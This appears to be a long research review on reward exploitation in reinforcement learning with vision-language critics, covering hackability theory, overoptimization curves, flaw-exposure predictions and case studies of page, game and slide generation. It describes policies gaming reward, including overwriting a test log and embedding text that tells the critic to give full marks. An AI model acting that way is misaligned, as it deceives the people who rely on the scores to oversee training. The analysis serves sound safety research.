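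Agreement between two models is a poor substitute for agreement with people. In *FronTalk* (2026), three model judges ranked the models they evaluated in the same order, yet model and human verdicts on usability matched only 69.3% of the time. In *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks from real workplaces, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave similar scores to visual outputs, with a correlation of 0.87 over 1,428 cases. But Sonnet's scores had a correlation of −0.26 with people's scores on 24 visual outputs, compared with 0.79 on 24 text outputs. With only 24 cases, the true correlation for visual outputs could lie between roughly −0.6 and 0.2, but strong agreement is still unlikely. If two judges make the same mistakes, training a policy with one and evaluating it with the other won't reveal them.

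### The argument from agreement

Getting from these figures to a trustworthy reward takes an argument with three premises:

1. The critic agrees with people on a sample of pages.
2. The pages that the policy writes during training resemble that sample.
3. The critic's remaining mistakes are not ones that the policy can learn to bring about.

If all three hold, training on the critic's scores should produce pages that people like better.

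The evidence that judges agree with people on sampled pages is moderately good. Most judges do clearly better than guessing, at least when they compare two pages directly. The margin depends on the set-up and on whose preferences the judges are measured against, because experts and the original voters in WebDevJudge often disagreed.

The resemblance between the sampled pages and those a critic scores in training is more doubtful. The ReLook preprint argues that ArtifactsBench's evidence of agreement with people carries over to its own evaluation, because its test requests come from that benchmark. But that evidence comes from engineers' scores of six other models' pages, not of pages by a policy trained against a critic. WebUIProof did include its trained policy when it compared its tester with people. Samples may also leave out some of what a policy produces early in training. WebDevJudge,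 for instance, excludes pages that fail to start or come out blank.

Pages in a GRPO group are also harder to tell apart than pages by different models. Two attempts by one policy may differ by only 4 points, and a critic with random errors of 5 points misranks 29% of such pairs when it scores the pages separately. It would misrank only 0.2% of pairs that differ by 20 points. A study that compares strong models with weak ones therefore mostly tests the critic on pairs that are easy to rank.

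### Random and systematic mistakes

Whether a policy can learn to bring about the critic's mistakes depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose a critic's scores for booking pages contain random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. It also gives 3 points too many to any page with a colour gradient and densely packed cards, whether or not they help the guest. In this example, the average error on pages with that style develops as follows:

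| Pages averaged | Typical size of the random part | Preference for the style |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 3 points |
| 100 | 1 point | 3 points |
| 10,000 | 0.1 points | 3 points |

Noise in a critic's score for a single page hides its preference for a style. Over 10,000 rollouts, the noise nearly cancels out because it helps and hurts the style equally often, while the preference favors the style in every group that contains pages both with and without it. If the critic prefers color gradients, this push stops once every page has one, because the bonus then cancels within the group. A preference for density keeps pushing if the critic gives more points for every extra card.

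An agreement study would almost certainly miss a critic's preference for gradients. Suppose half of all pages have gradients, regardless of quality, and the pages in each pair differ by 10 points in true quality. The preference would lower the share of pairs the critic ranks correctly from 76.0% to only 75.8%, because the extra points go to the better page about as often as the worse one. Detecting a difference that small would take well over 100,000 pairs. Comparing the critic's average error on pages with and without gradients would be much easier, but a researcher would have to suspect gradients first.

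Features unrelated to quality can sway vision-language judges. WebDevJudge also reports patterns in judges' errors, such as trusting code that looks relevant and preferring the exact words of the request. The model being trained controls both the code and the wording, so it could learn to exploit these patterns.

### Can a noisy critic still teach?

Defenders of visual critics can reply that a reward doesn't need to be accurate on every page. If the critic ranks 71% of pairs correctly and its mistakes are random, then out of 100 comparisons, 71 push the policy in the right direction and 29 in the wrong one, for a net push of 42. A perfect critic would give 100, so the policy would need about 2.4 times as many comparisons for the same net push, but it would still move towards better pages.

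ReLook offers some support for this. Its critic had an agreement rate of only about 71% in the ArtifactsBench study, yet the annotators in ReLook's blind study preferred the trained policy's pages to the untrained model's.

However, this reply holds only if the errors are random, meaning that the critic's average error is the same for every kind of page the policy could learn to write, including kinds it hardly ever writes at first. A sample of ordinary pages contains few examples of those kinds, which is one reason accuracy on a fixed sample poorly predicts whether a policy will exploit the critic. Even random errors do harm when a program keeps the best of many attempts, as in ReLook's Forced Optimization.

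## What reward exploitation is and when it sets in

Reward exploitation, a rise in the proxy reward that training produces without a matching rise in real quality, is a change over time, so no single page can demonstrate it. Researchers have to compare both the critic's average score and the real quality of the pages before and after training. Suppose guests rate a hotel's booking pages from 0 to 100, and four training runs end like this:

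| Run | Critic's average score | Guests' average rating | Exploitation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 → 70 | 50 → 68 | no |
| B | 50 → 80 | 50 → 55 | yes, although the pages improved slightly |
| C | 50 → 80 | 50 → 40 | yes |
| D | 50 → 50 | 30 → 30 | no |

In run D the critic overrates the pages by 20 points, but training hasn't changed anything. A critic's error becomes exploitation only if the policy learns to produce more of whatever triggers the error. The food-donation site that scored 5 out of 5 in WebGen-Agent despite leading to a blank page is therefore evidence of a critic's error, but not of exploitation.

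A weak policy can write the same faulty pages without exploiting the reward. A small model that has never learned to attach a calendar to a date field will write dead fields whatever the reward. Showing exploitation requires evidence that dead fields became more common as the score rose.

Exploitation can also occur when the critic makes no mistake. ReLook's policy, for example, stopped asking for feedback, which avoided a penalty. GRPO makes a rewarded dead field more likely whether or not the model intends to trick the critic.

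### Tampering with the score

A policy can also raise its reward by interfering with the scoring. For example, a generated page could contain a script that overwrites the test program's error log. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, treat such tampering as a special case of reward hacking. It fits the definition used here because the score rises and the page doesn't improve. They also consider the boundary between tampering and other reward hacking imprecise. Text on the page that tells the critic to give full marks, for instance, doesn't alter the scoring program, but it isn't an ordinary design choice either.

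Wang and colleagues sort exploitation by what the policy exploits. On the booking page, this could be a surface feature the critic rewards (a colour gradient), a shortcut the critic can't distinguish from real work (a calendar icon with no calendar), a weakness of the critic as a judge (the text addressed to it), or the environment around it (the overwritten log). A more accurate critic would help with the gradient but not with the overwritten log.

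### Taste, and pages that are prettier but less accessible

A proxy can disagree with people and still be valid, because people also disagree with one another. *When Optimization Meets Human Intent* (2026) makes this point about image generation. If a critic prefers dark pages and half of people prefer light ones, neither preference is mistaken.

Training can push every page toward the style that one critic scores highest. If a critic scores dark pages higher, for example, training may make all of a hotel's booking pages dark, which raises the critic's score but leaves the guests' average rating unchanged. This is exploitation if the hotel wanted pages that its guests like better, but not if it wanted dark pages. Anyone who claims exploitation therefore has to define quality, preferably before seeing the results.

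Suppose instead that training makes the model use pale grey text and remove the outline that marks the selected field. Ninety of 100 guests find the new pages elegant and rate them 10 points higher. The other ten, who have poor eyesight or navigate by keyboard, can no longer make a booking and rate the pages 60 points lower. The average rating rises by 3 points, so by that standard real quality has improved slightly. If the hotel requires accessibility, the pages have become worse and the critic's higher score is exploitation. The definition of exploitation doesn't determine which standard is right.

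### When a proxy can mislead at all

Skalse and colleagues asked whether improving a policy according to the proxy could ever make it worse according to the true reward. They call the two rewards *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

true(π) < true(π′) and proxy(π) > proxy(π′)

Each term is the policy's average reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, so raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

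Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because it never ranks a set of rooms above one that the owner likes more. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. The rooms' relative values matter too. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 points to the owner, a proxy that gives 1 point for each scores the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone (worth 3).

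The main theorem covers all policies that act partly at random, as language models do. Over this set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same score. The simplest version of the proof uses a policy that tosses a weighted coin to decide whether to behave as well or as badly as possible by both rewards. Suppose another policy earns the same true reward as a coin-tossing policy that behaves well 60% of the time, but the same proxy reward as one that behaves well 80% of the time. A coin-tossing policy that behaves well 70% of the time then earns a higher true reward but a lower proxy reward than this other policy, so the rewards rank the two policies in opposite orders. To rule this out, the two percentages must be equal for every policy, which makes the rankings identical.

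For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues show that safe proxies with a different ranking exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second theorem by adding a condition on how the policies' behaviour varies.

So we should expect any realistic visual critic to be hackable, but this is a weak conclusion. Training may never reach the policies on which the two rewards disagree, and Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also covers cases where excellent pages get low scores, which training on the score is unlikely to find. The theorem also assumes that policies can vary freely, but a real network can represent only some of them.

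*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as a fall in true reward below the base policy's level after training on a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. The threshold is clear, but only run C of the four runs in the table would count as hacking. Run B would not, even though 25 of its 30 points of apparent progress aren't real.

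### The overoptimization curves of 2022

The classic measurements of how exploitation develops come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Repeated human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's labels for pairs of text answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

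They compared two methods of optimisation. In *best-of-n* sampling, the model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing any weights. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO. In both cases they measured how far the result had moved from the initial policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence between them. The gold score, relative to its starting value, followed these formulas:

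- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how fast quality rises at first, and β reflects how strongly further optimisation counteracts that rise. Both depend on the proxy and the method.

Take α = 1 and β = 0.1 for best-of-n. The true reward then peaks at a distance of 5 and is back to zero at 10. The divergence for n samples is log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can calculate how many samples each distance requires:

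| Samples | Distance d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.84 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 2.16 |
| about 200 billion | 5 | 2.50 (peak) |
| about 10⁴⁴ | 10 | 0 |

With these coefficients, best-of-n would not reach its peak in practice, because that would take 200 billion samples of a web page. The largest experiment by Gao and colleagues used 60,000. A weaker proxy has a higher β, and at a β of 0.25 the peak would come at a distance of 2, after only about 150 samples.

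The coefficients for reinforcement learning aren't directly comparable to those for best-of-n. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the true reward under reinforcement learning would peak at a distance of 2.7 and return to zero at 7.4. Reinforcement learning also needed a much larger distance than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, so distance isn't a fair way to compare the methods.

Random errors in the proxy can't explain why quality falls. Suppose the quality of pages varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the critic adds independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. A page that scores 10 points higher is then, on average, better by

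10 × 10² ÷ (10² + 5²) = 8 points

The critic's scores overstate the improvement, but higher scores still mean better pages. For this reason, Run A, where the rating rose by 18 points and the score by 20, would be unremarkable. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers that differ from those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy that has learned to prefer longer answers may keep rewarding length when answers are already far too long.

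Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem. Policy size made little difference, since the gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score at a given distance, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

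The gold model was a language model with the same architecture as the proxies. The experiment therefore couldn't detect errors that the gold model shared with the proxies, or cases where its judgments differed from people's.

### What later work confirmed and changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. Quality was again measured using a model, by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers.

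*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reviews work that describes other patterns besides a rise followed by a fall: steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. Which pattern occurs depends on how the proxy's errors relate to the behaviour that training favours. For instance, a model can't exploit an error that is the same for every page.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the amount of preference data limits the gain. They found that true reward grows roughly in proportion to

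√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, moving the policy further brings no more real improvement and risks overoptimization. Data raises this limit slowly. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 25%. Their gold standard was still a model, this time with 70 billion parameters. The formula is also hard to apply to a general vision-language model used as a critic, because such a model has no countable set of comparisons behind its judgement of web pages.

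### Which flaw a policy exploits first

These curves describe how much quality changes, but not which of a critic's weaknesses a policy will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* Their judges were language models that compared an answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one and returned yes or no. Such judges sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics.

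Training can reinforce a flaw only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. The researchers therefore multiplied the two rates:

exposure = how often the policy produces the flaw × how often the judge accepts it

The second factor is the judge's false-positive rate for that flaw. The product of the two factors and the number of rollouts is the expected number of rewarded cases per training step, which is the unit used for the exposure figures below.

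The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced any of the 14 flaws under study in only 19 of 174,760 responses by itself, so the researchers planted the flaws in its fine-tuning data. Each flaw made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares so that every flaw received each share once. Together, the planted answers replaced about a quarter of the data.

They then ran GRPO for 300 steps in 36 main runs with seven judges, using 256 rollouts per step. A hidden checker identified answers that were wrong but accepted. A flaw counted as exploited when its share of such answers had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs. The researchers also did six runs with only two planted flaws each, and four in which a rule masked one flaw by always rejecting it. The table shows how often each measure, taken before training,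 correctly predicted the first flaw that the policy exploited:

| Predictor | Main runs with exploitation (12) | Two planted flaws (6) | One flaw masked (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Production rate alone | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The runs with two flaws are a demanding test because the researchers chose each pair so that exposure disagreed with one of the simpler measures. The planted answers also made up only 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data.

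In the masked runs, blocking the flaw with the highest false-positive rate didn't change which flaw the policy exploited first. When the flaw it had exploited first in the original run was blocked, the policy exploited a different one only 10 or 20 steps later. The single wrong prediction involved a flaw that the judge accepted 30% of the time. This was hardly more than the 26% acceptance rate for all the policy's answers, so the flaw brought little extra reward and didn't spread.

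### The same calculation for a booking page

Suppose a policy writes 256 booking pages per training step, and a visual critic accepts or rejects each one. An audit before training finds two flaws: a date field with no script behind it and a calendar that is only a picture.

| Flaw | Produced | Accepted | Rewarded cases per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead date field | 4% | 30% | 256 × 0.04 × 0.30 = 3.07 |
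| Picture of a calendar | 0.5% | 90% | 256 × 0.005 × 0.90 = 1.15 |

The dead field is the greater concern when measured by exposure, because the policy writes it eight times as often as the picture. Testing only the critic would suggest the picture instead, since the critic nearly always accepts it.

As the masked run showed, though, GRPO rewards a flaw only if the critic accepts it more often than the average page. Lyu and colleagues also tested a score that allows for this by replacing the false-positive rate with its difference from the overall acceptance rate. (It also divides by a term that is the same for both flaws, so we can ignore it here.)

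| Pages accepted overall | Dead date field | Picture of a calendar |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4% × 15% = 0.60% | 0.5% × 75% = 0.38% |
| 25% | 4% × 5% = 0.20% | 0.5% × 65% = 0.33% |
| 35% | 4% × −5% = −0.20% | 0.5% × 55% = 0.28% |

The prediction changes when the critic accepts more than about 21% of pages. With a lenient critic, the dead field would even become less common. This refined score predicted the first exploited flaws in the mathematics runs as well as exposure did, and it better explained why some flaws with high exposure never spread.

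The flaw that spreads first may not last. In three of the six runs with two planted flaws, the other flaw had taken over by the end. Once most pages in a group have a dead field, the average acceptance rate is near 30%. A picture of a calendar is accepted 90% of the time, so it then earns well above the average if the policy still produces it.

### Why exploitation appeared only on hard problems

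Half of the core runs used hard problems, which the untrained policy solved once or twice in eight attempts, and the other half used easy ones, which it solved five to seven times. Among the runs with planted flaws, the policy exploited a judge in 12 of the 21 with hard problems and in none of the 12 with easy ones. The judges were equally lenient on both sets, accepting 14.7% of the planted answers in each.

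The likely reason is the way GRPO scales rewards. Suppose one of eight answers gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so the lone success receives an advantage of (1 − 0.125) ÷ 0.354, or about 2.5. (This divides the sum of squares by seven, as Lyu and colleagues do. Dividing by eight, as in the earlier examples, would give 2.6.) The advantage shrinks as more answers succeed:

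| Accepted answers out of eight | Advantage of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 |
| 2 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 0 |

When the critic accepts a flawed answer to a hard problem, that answer may be the only one that earns any reward, whereas on an easy problem several correct answers earn reward too. However, the two sets of problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the difference in results.

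The same arithmetic applies to graded scores. If seven pages fail the render gate and the eighth scores 0.1, its advantage is still 2.47. Training on a difficult request could therefore strongly reinforce a low-scoring page just because it was the only one to render.

The study's main weakness is that the flaws were artificial. In three comparison runs without planted answers, no exploitation occurred within 300 steps. We don't know how common such flaws would be in a model that learned them from its training data. The policy was also small, and the tasks were text-only mathematics problems with a single correct integer. The researchers knew all 14 flaws in advance, whereas a larger policy writing web pages might find one that nobody thought to look for. Exposure seems a sensible measure for choosing which known flaws of a visual critic to worry about, but that would be extrapolating from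 this study.

### How soon exploitation sets in

Flaws with higher exposure also spread sooner. In the main runs, the step at which exploitation set in was roughly 280 divided by the exposure, which gives about step 90 for an exposure of 3.07. If the same relation held for web pages, which is a large assumption, a 40-step run like ReLook's would end well before this flaw took hold.

This relation doesn't hold across training settings. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) analysed 325 training runs on programming problems with two deliberate loopholes in the scoring, and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts exploit a loophole. Policies that exploited the loopholes more often at the start didn't always reach onset sooner, and onset varied by chance between runs with identical settings. Onset came earlier with more rollouts per problem and when easy problems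 were presented before hard ones. These findings are compatible with the Columbia results because Lyu and colleagues compared flaws within a single set of training settings, whereas Deng and colleagues varied the settings.

Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that learns from a few small runs. It predicted the typical onset of exploitation for new settings with an error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five runs with those settings. A program could detect the exploits in their experiments, but a date field that doesn't work is harder to detect, so collecting the same data for a visual critic would take much more work.

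*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines onset differently. The researchers planted known biases in judges that score text with a rubric. They set onset at the step where the biased score had diverged from a clean one and the matching shortcut had also become common in high-scoring answers. Onset varied greatly with the bias. Because the definitions differ across studies, an onset at step 100 in one study may describe an earlier stage of exploitation than an onset at step 100 in another.

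### Exploitation in models that read images

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how the design of a reward affects exploitation when the evidence is visual. The models in the study answer questions about images and aren't trained to write code, and most of the rewards are simple rules rather than visual critics. The next section covers WebCatalyst, a case from web pages.

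In the main task, a model sees an image with a question and has to answer if the request is harmless and refuse if it is risky. The researchers compared three rewards:

- The outcome reward depends only on whether the model refused and on the risk label. It favours refusal in unclear cases.
- The answer reward adds points for words that also appear in a reference answer.
- The evidence reward adds points for naming things that are in the image, using a prepared list of words, and deducts points for unsupported words.

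After training, a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, acted as an *oracle* and labelled each response as reward hacking or not. The table shows the percentage that it labelled as hacking on clear-cut questions:

| Reward | 2B model | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Answer | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Evidence | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Larger models and the answer reward both reduced hacking. With the outcome reward, the oracle still rated 54.9% of the 32B model's responses as worse than those it gave before reinforcement learning. With the answer reward, this fell to 26.4%, and average quality improved. Unclear questions made hacking more common throughout.

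The evidence reward did 2 to 3 points worse than the simpler answer reward at every size. Yao and colleagues suggest that the models learned to mention objects without using them in their reasoning. Each figure is based on 320 questions, so any one of these gaps could be due to chance, but all four go in the same direction.

The hacking rate doesn't directly measure exploitation as defined here, because the oracle's instructions count a needless refusal or an answer that ignores the image as hacking even if the model would have given it before training. The researchers therefore also report a *newly rewarded failure rate*, which is the share of responses labelled as hacking among only the questions where the trained model earned a higher proxy reward than the earlier model. In several settings this rate was higher than the overall one, so the gains in reward went disproportionately to bad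 responses. But the earlier model may also have answered some of these questions badly, so the measure doesn't fully separate new failures from old ones.

Results on a second task, answering questions about charts, resemble those of run B. When the researchers rewarded only the format of the answer, the reward rose to 4.7 times its initial value, but accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its initial value.

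A comparison of training algorithms used an extreme reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and −1 for most other responses. The hacking rate was 48% to 53% with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the rate was 67.2% for the 2B model and 45.5% for the 8B model.

GRPO's apparent resistance to reward exploitation may depend on the size of the rewards. If one response out of eight earns 5 and the rest earn −1, plain RLOO gives it an advantage of 6, whereas GRPO's scaling reduces this to about 2.5. With rewards of 1 and 0, as in the Columbia study, RLOO would give a lone success an advantage of only 1, while GRPO would still give it about 2.5. GRPO's resistance could therefore disappear or reverse with the smaller rewards that are common for web pages.

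On the chart task, the researchers also replaced the word list with a vision-language model that judged whether an answer fitted the image. The hacking rate fell from 10.0% with the answer reward to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps if the verifier is reliable and otherwise does harm. This is plausible, but they tested the word list and the visual judge on different tasks. On the chart task, Qwen3-VL-235B was also both the judge in training and the oracle afterwards, so the oracle wasn't an independent check.

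## Exploitation observed when a vision-language model gives the reward

The most fully described case from web code is WebCatalyst, which Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Microsoft Research built to train a model that writes browser games. Their critic plays each game before scoring it. When they trained the model on these scores alone, its games worked better but looked worse, and a widely used website benchmark showed only the improvement.

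### A critic that plays the game

The policy is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time. The researchers collected Reddit posts about game development and rewrote them as requests for a complete game in one HTML file. In each of 40 training steps, the policy wrote five games for each of 16 requests, for a total of 640 requests and 3,200 games.

Suppose the hotel wants a game for its lobby screen, in which a porter catches falling suitcases. The scoring works like this:

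1. A GUI agent looks at a screenshot, reads part of the code and chooses an action, such as holding down an arrow key. It takes at most eight actions. The browser's clock stops while the agent decides, so no suitcases fall in the meantime.
2. After each action, a step-level judge compares the screenshots from before and after. It scores the new screen and the change, and it separates the agent's mistakes (the click missed the button) from the game's (the click hit the button and nothing happened).
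3. An overall judge turns the step reports into a score from 0 to 100.

GPT-5.6 Terra fills all three roles, at a cost of about $0.34 per game.

The overall judge receives the step-level judge's marks and descriptions, but no screenshots, and rates seven qualities. Reliable interaction and fit with the request count for 20% each, visual stability and aesthetics for 15% each, and clear feedback, legibility and progress for 10% each. (In the printed prompt, fit with the request counts for only 10%, so the weights add up to 90%.) The judge can also cap the score, for example at 35 if the start button does nothing.

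### Better function, worse looks

The researchers added the parts of their method one at a time and measured accuracy on websites with WebGen-Bench. The other scores come from 156 requests for small games in Cookie-Bench, and the total is the average of aesthetics and functionality.

| Training | Website accuracy | Game aesthetics | Game functionality | Game total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 81.5 | 56.1 | 68.8 |
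| GUI judge alone | 52.2 | 71.3 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| Plus anchor from the policy's own pages | 55.5 | 82.7 | 57.3 | 70.0 |
| Anchor from GPT-5.5's pages instead | 56.8 | 82.3 | 58.2 | 70.3 |
| Plus Action-Trace Credit | 56.9 | 87.5 | 63.2 | 75.3 |

When the GUI judge alone gave the reward, functionality rose by 4.4 points and aesthetics fell by 10.2. Wang and colleagues explain that the policy had simplified its games and left out features, keeping a few interactions that the agent could easily verify. Less can go wrong in a game where a porter slides left and right on a grey background than in one where he runs through a detailed lobby.

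They attribute the loss to a judge that overlooks visual decline when function improves. The weights could produce the same result even if the judge noticed the decline. If a plain version of the suitcase game loses 20 points for aesthetics and gains 20 for reliability, the weighted changes are −3 and +4, so its score rises by one point. The short session also reduces the penalty for omissions. An agent that takes eight actions will seldom reach a third level, and the overall judge's instructions warn against capping the score at 60 merely because some requested items didn't appear.

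Whether this run counts as exploitation depends on how much weight function gets relative to looks. The games got worse on the benchmark's score, which weights the two equally, but they would count as better if function had more than about 70% of the weight.

Meanwhile, accuracy on WebGen-Bench rose from 48.8 to 52.2. Most of its tests check stated conditions, which a plain page can meet as well as a rich one, so a team tracking only this benchmark would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

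### Visual Anchor

The remedy compares each game with a reference. Before training, GPT-5.5 writes a game for every request, and the GUI agent plays it. The program keeps the highest-scoring screenshot of the reference and of the policy's game. A judge then looks at the pair and returns a penalty D from 0 to 100 for how much worse the policy's game looks. The reward is

r = (R − D) ÷ 100

where R is the overall judge's score. D is zero if the policy's game looks as good as the reference or better. The judge is also told to give no penalty by default when the two screenshots' earlier scores are within 8 points of each other.

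Suppose the plain suitcase game scores 80 and the richer one 72. Without the anchor, training favours the plain game. With the anchor, if the plain game looks clearly worse than the reference (D = 25) and the richer one matches it (D = 0), the rewards become 0.55 and 0.72, and training favours the richer game.

This penalty uses only each game's best moment, so a game with a good title screen could avoid it despite an ugly second level. The step-level judge would still evaluate that level if the agent reached it.

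In the ablation, both anchors brought aesthetics back to slightly above the starting point, but the gain in function fell from 4.4 points to 1.2 with the policy's own earlier pages as references, and to 2.1 with GPT-5.5's. That would make sense if some of the original gain came from simplification.

With the weaker references as anchors, several scores improved early in training and then declined, while the run with GPT-5.5's references stayed fairly stable. Wang and colleagues suggest that a weak reference leaves the model more room to get worse without a penalty. They appear to have trained each version only once, so chance may explain some of the difference.

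### Action-Trace Credit

Standard GRPO gives every token in a page the same advantage. Action-Trace Credit uses the browser's debugging tools to record which JavaScript functions ran during each action that the step-level judge called successful. The program finds the tokens of those functions and changes their weight to

1 + 0.5 × (sign of the advantage) × 0.9^depth

Depth is 0 for the function that was running, 1 for the one that called it, and so on. In a game with a positive advantage, the function that moves the porter gets a weight of 1.5, its caller gets 1.45, and code that took no part in a successful action gets 1. In a game with a negative advantage, the same function gets 0.5, so training does less to discourage the code that worked. The program then rescales the weights to keep the game's average advantage the same.

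Action-Trace Credit brought the largest improvement in the games, 5.0 points in function and 5.2 in aesthetics. The gain in aesthetics is surprising because the recorded functions mostly handle interaction. Faster learning may explain it, since runs without Action-Trace Credit needed about 1.84 times as many steps to reach a comparable score from the critic.

However, it is unclear which training steps the ablation compares. The paper's training curves show that the version without Action-Trace Credit needed about 70 steps to reach 56–57% on WebGen-Bench, so its score of 56.8 in the ablation suggests that the rows don't all come from step 40.

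Action-Trace Credit also depends on the judge's verdicts. If the judge accepts a "Book" button that only changes its own label, the code behind that button gets the extra credit, so the false positive does more harm than under plain GRPO.

### Who checked the result

Models also did the final scoring. On Cookie-Bench, Qwen3.8-27B planned and ran the tests and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed them. On WebGen-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-32B operated the pages. None of these models supplied the reward in the main run, which makes the results more credible, but the 10-point fall in aesthetics is still a difference between one set of models' scores and another's.

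The researchers used human ratings only to check the critic. They tried and rated more than 70 games and pages by seven or eight models, without knowing which model had written each one, and compared their ratings with the critic's. The correlation was 0.81 for GPT-5.6 Terra, 0.84 for Qwen3.8-27B, 0.61 for the older Qwen3.6-27B, and 0.07 for a judge that read only the source code. None of the rated games or pages is described as coming from the trained policy.

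Wang and colleagues also trained a policy with each of the two Qwen models as the judge. With the older one, functionality again rose (from 56.1 to 62.4) while aesthetics fell (from 81.5 to 75.4). If this run included the anchor, as the description suggests, it offered limited protection when the judge was weak.

### The opposite loss: games that look good and don't play

*CogEvol* (2026), by the company CogEvol and Tsinghua University, describes a critic with the opposite weakness. Its models turn a course brief into slides or interactive pages, including simulations, diagrams and educational games. The first version of the reward for interactive pages used vision-language judges to rate still images of the pages for visual quality, content and layout on different screen sizes.

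The developers noticed the problem when they tried to improve games, the weakest type of page, by training on more of them. They made games a third of the training batch for a 4-billion-parameter model. Game scores fell by 12.1 points, while scores for the other types emphasised in the batch rose. An earlier run with few games had left game scores unchanged.

They then repeated the run with a new reward, keeping the same starting checkpoint, data and schedule. The new reward added a program that operates the page's controls in a real browser and records what happens, and a gate for pages that fail outright. Scores for games rose by 5.8 points. Because only the reward differed, this is a cleaner comparison than most in this field.

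A larger model shows the size of the effect. The developers scored three versions of it with the new reward:

| Type of page | Before training on interactive pages | Trained with old reward | Trained with new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 54.6 | 18.8 | 57.6 |
| Simulations | 62.8 | 64.7 | 64.4 |
| Learning pages | 60.5 | 67.2 | 66.1 |
| Code playgrounds | 50.7 | 59.1 | 53.6 |
| All pages | 60.5 | 59.6 | 63.7 |

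The old reward lowered the games' scores by 36 points but lowered the average over all pages by less than one, because only 60 of the 500 test cases were games. The old reward did better than the new one on learning pages and code playgrounds. A still image seems to show most of what matters on a page that people mainly read.

The developers call this reward hacking, but it doesn't fit the definition neatly. Even the old judge gave the large model's games 9.7 points less after training. The proxy for games therefore fell too, although by far less than the score that included playing them. The policy may have gained reward on other pages and carried their style over to games. What the comparison does establish is that the old judge missed most of the damage. (The two judges use different scales, so the exact share is uncertain.)

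The final model's 57.6 is less independent because the same score was its training reward. The developers also tested two versions by hand in complete courses, and testers found 6 of 24 pages unusable with the old reward and 3 of 30 with the new one. A gap at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about 14% of the time. The prompts also differed slightly between the rounds.

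### Slides that suit the critic slightly better than they suit people

With slides, the evidence is more direct but the effect is smaller. Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AeSlides*, trained GLM-4.7-Flash to write slides in HTML. In one version, GPT-5-mini looked at each slide and supplied the reward. In others, programs measured the slide's proportions, empty space, overlaps and balance. Two models and a group of people with experience in slide design then rated the results:

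| Reward in training | GPT-5-mini's score | GPT-5.2's score | People's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.654 | 3.988 | 3.314 |
| GPT-5-mini, from the image | 4.754 | 4.033 | 3.354 |
| Measured layout | 4.729 | 4.042 | 3.435 |
| Measured layout, each measure normalised separately | 4.771 | 4.058 | 3.561 |

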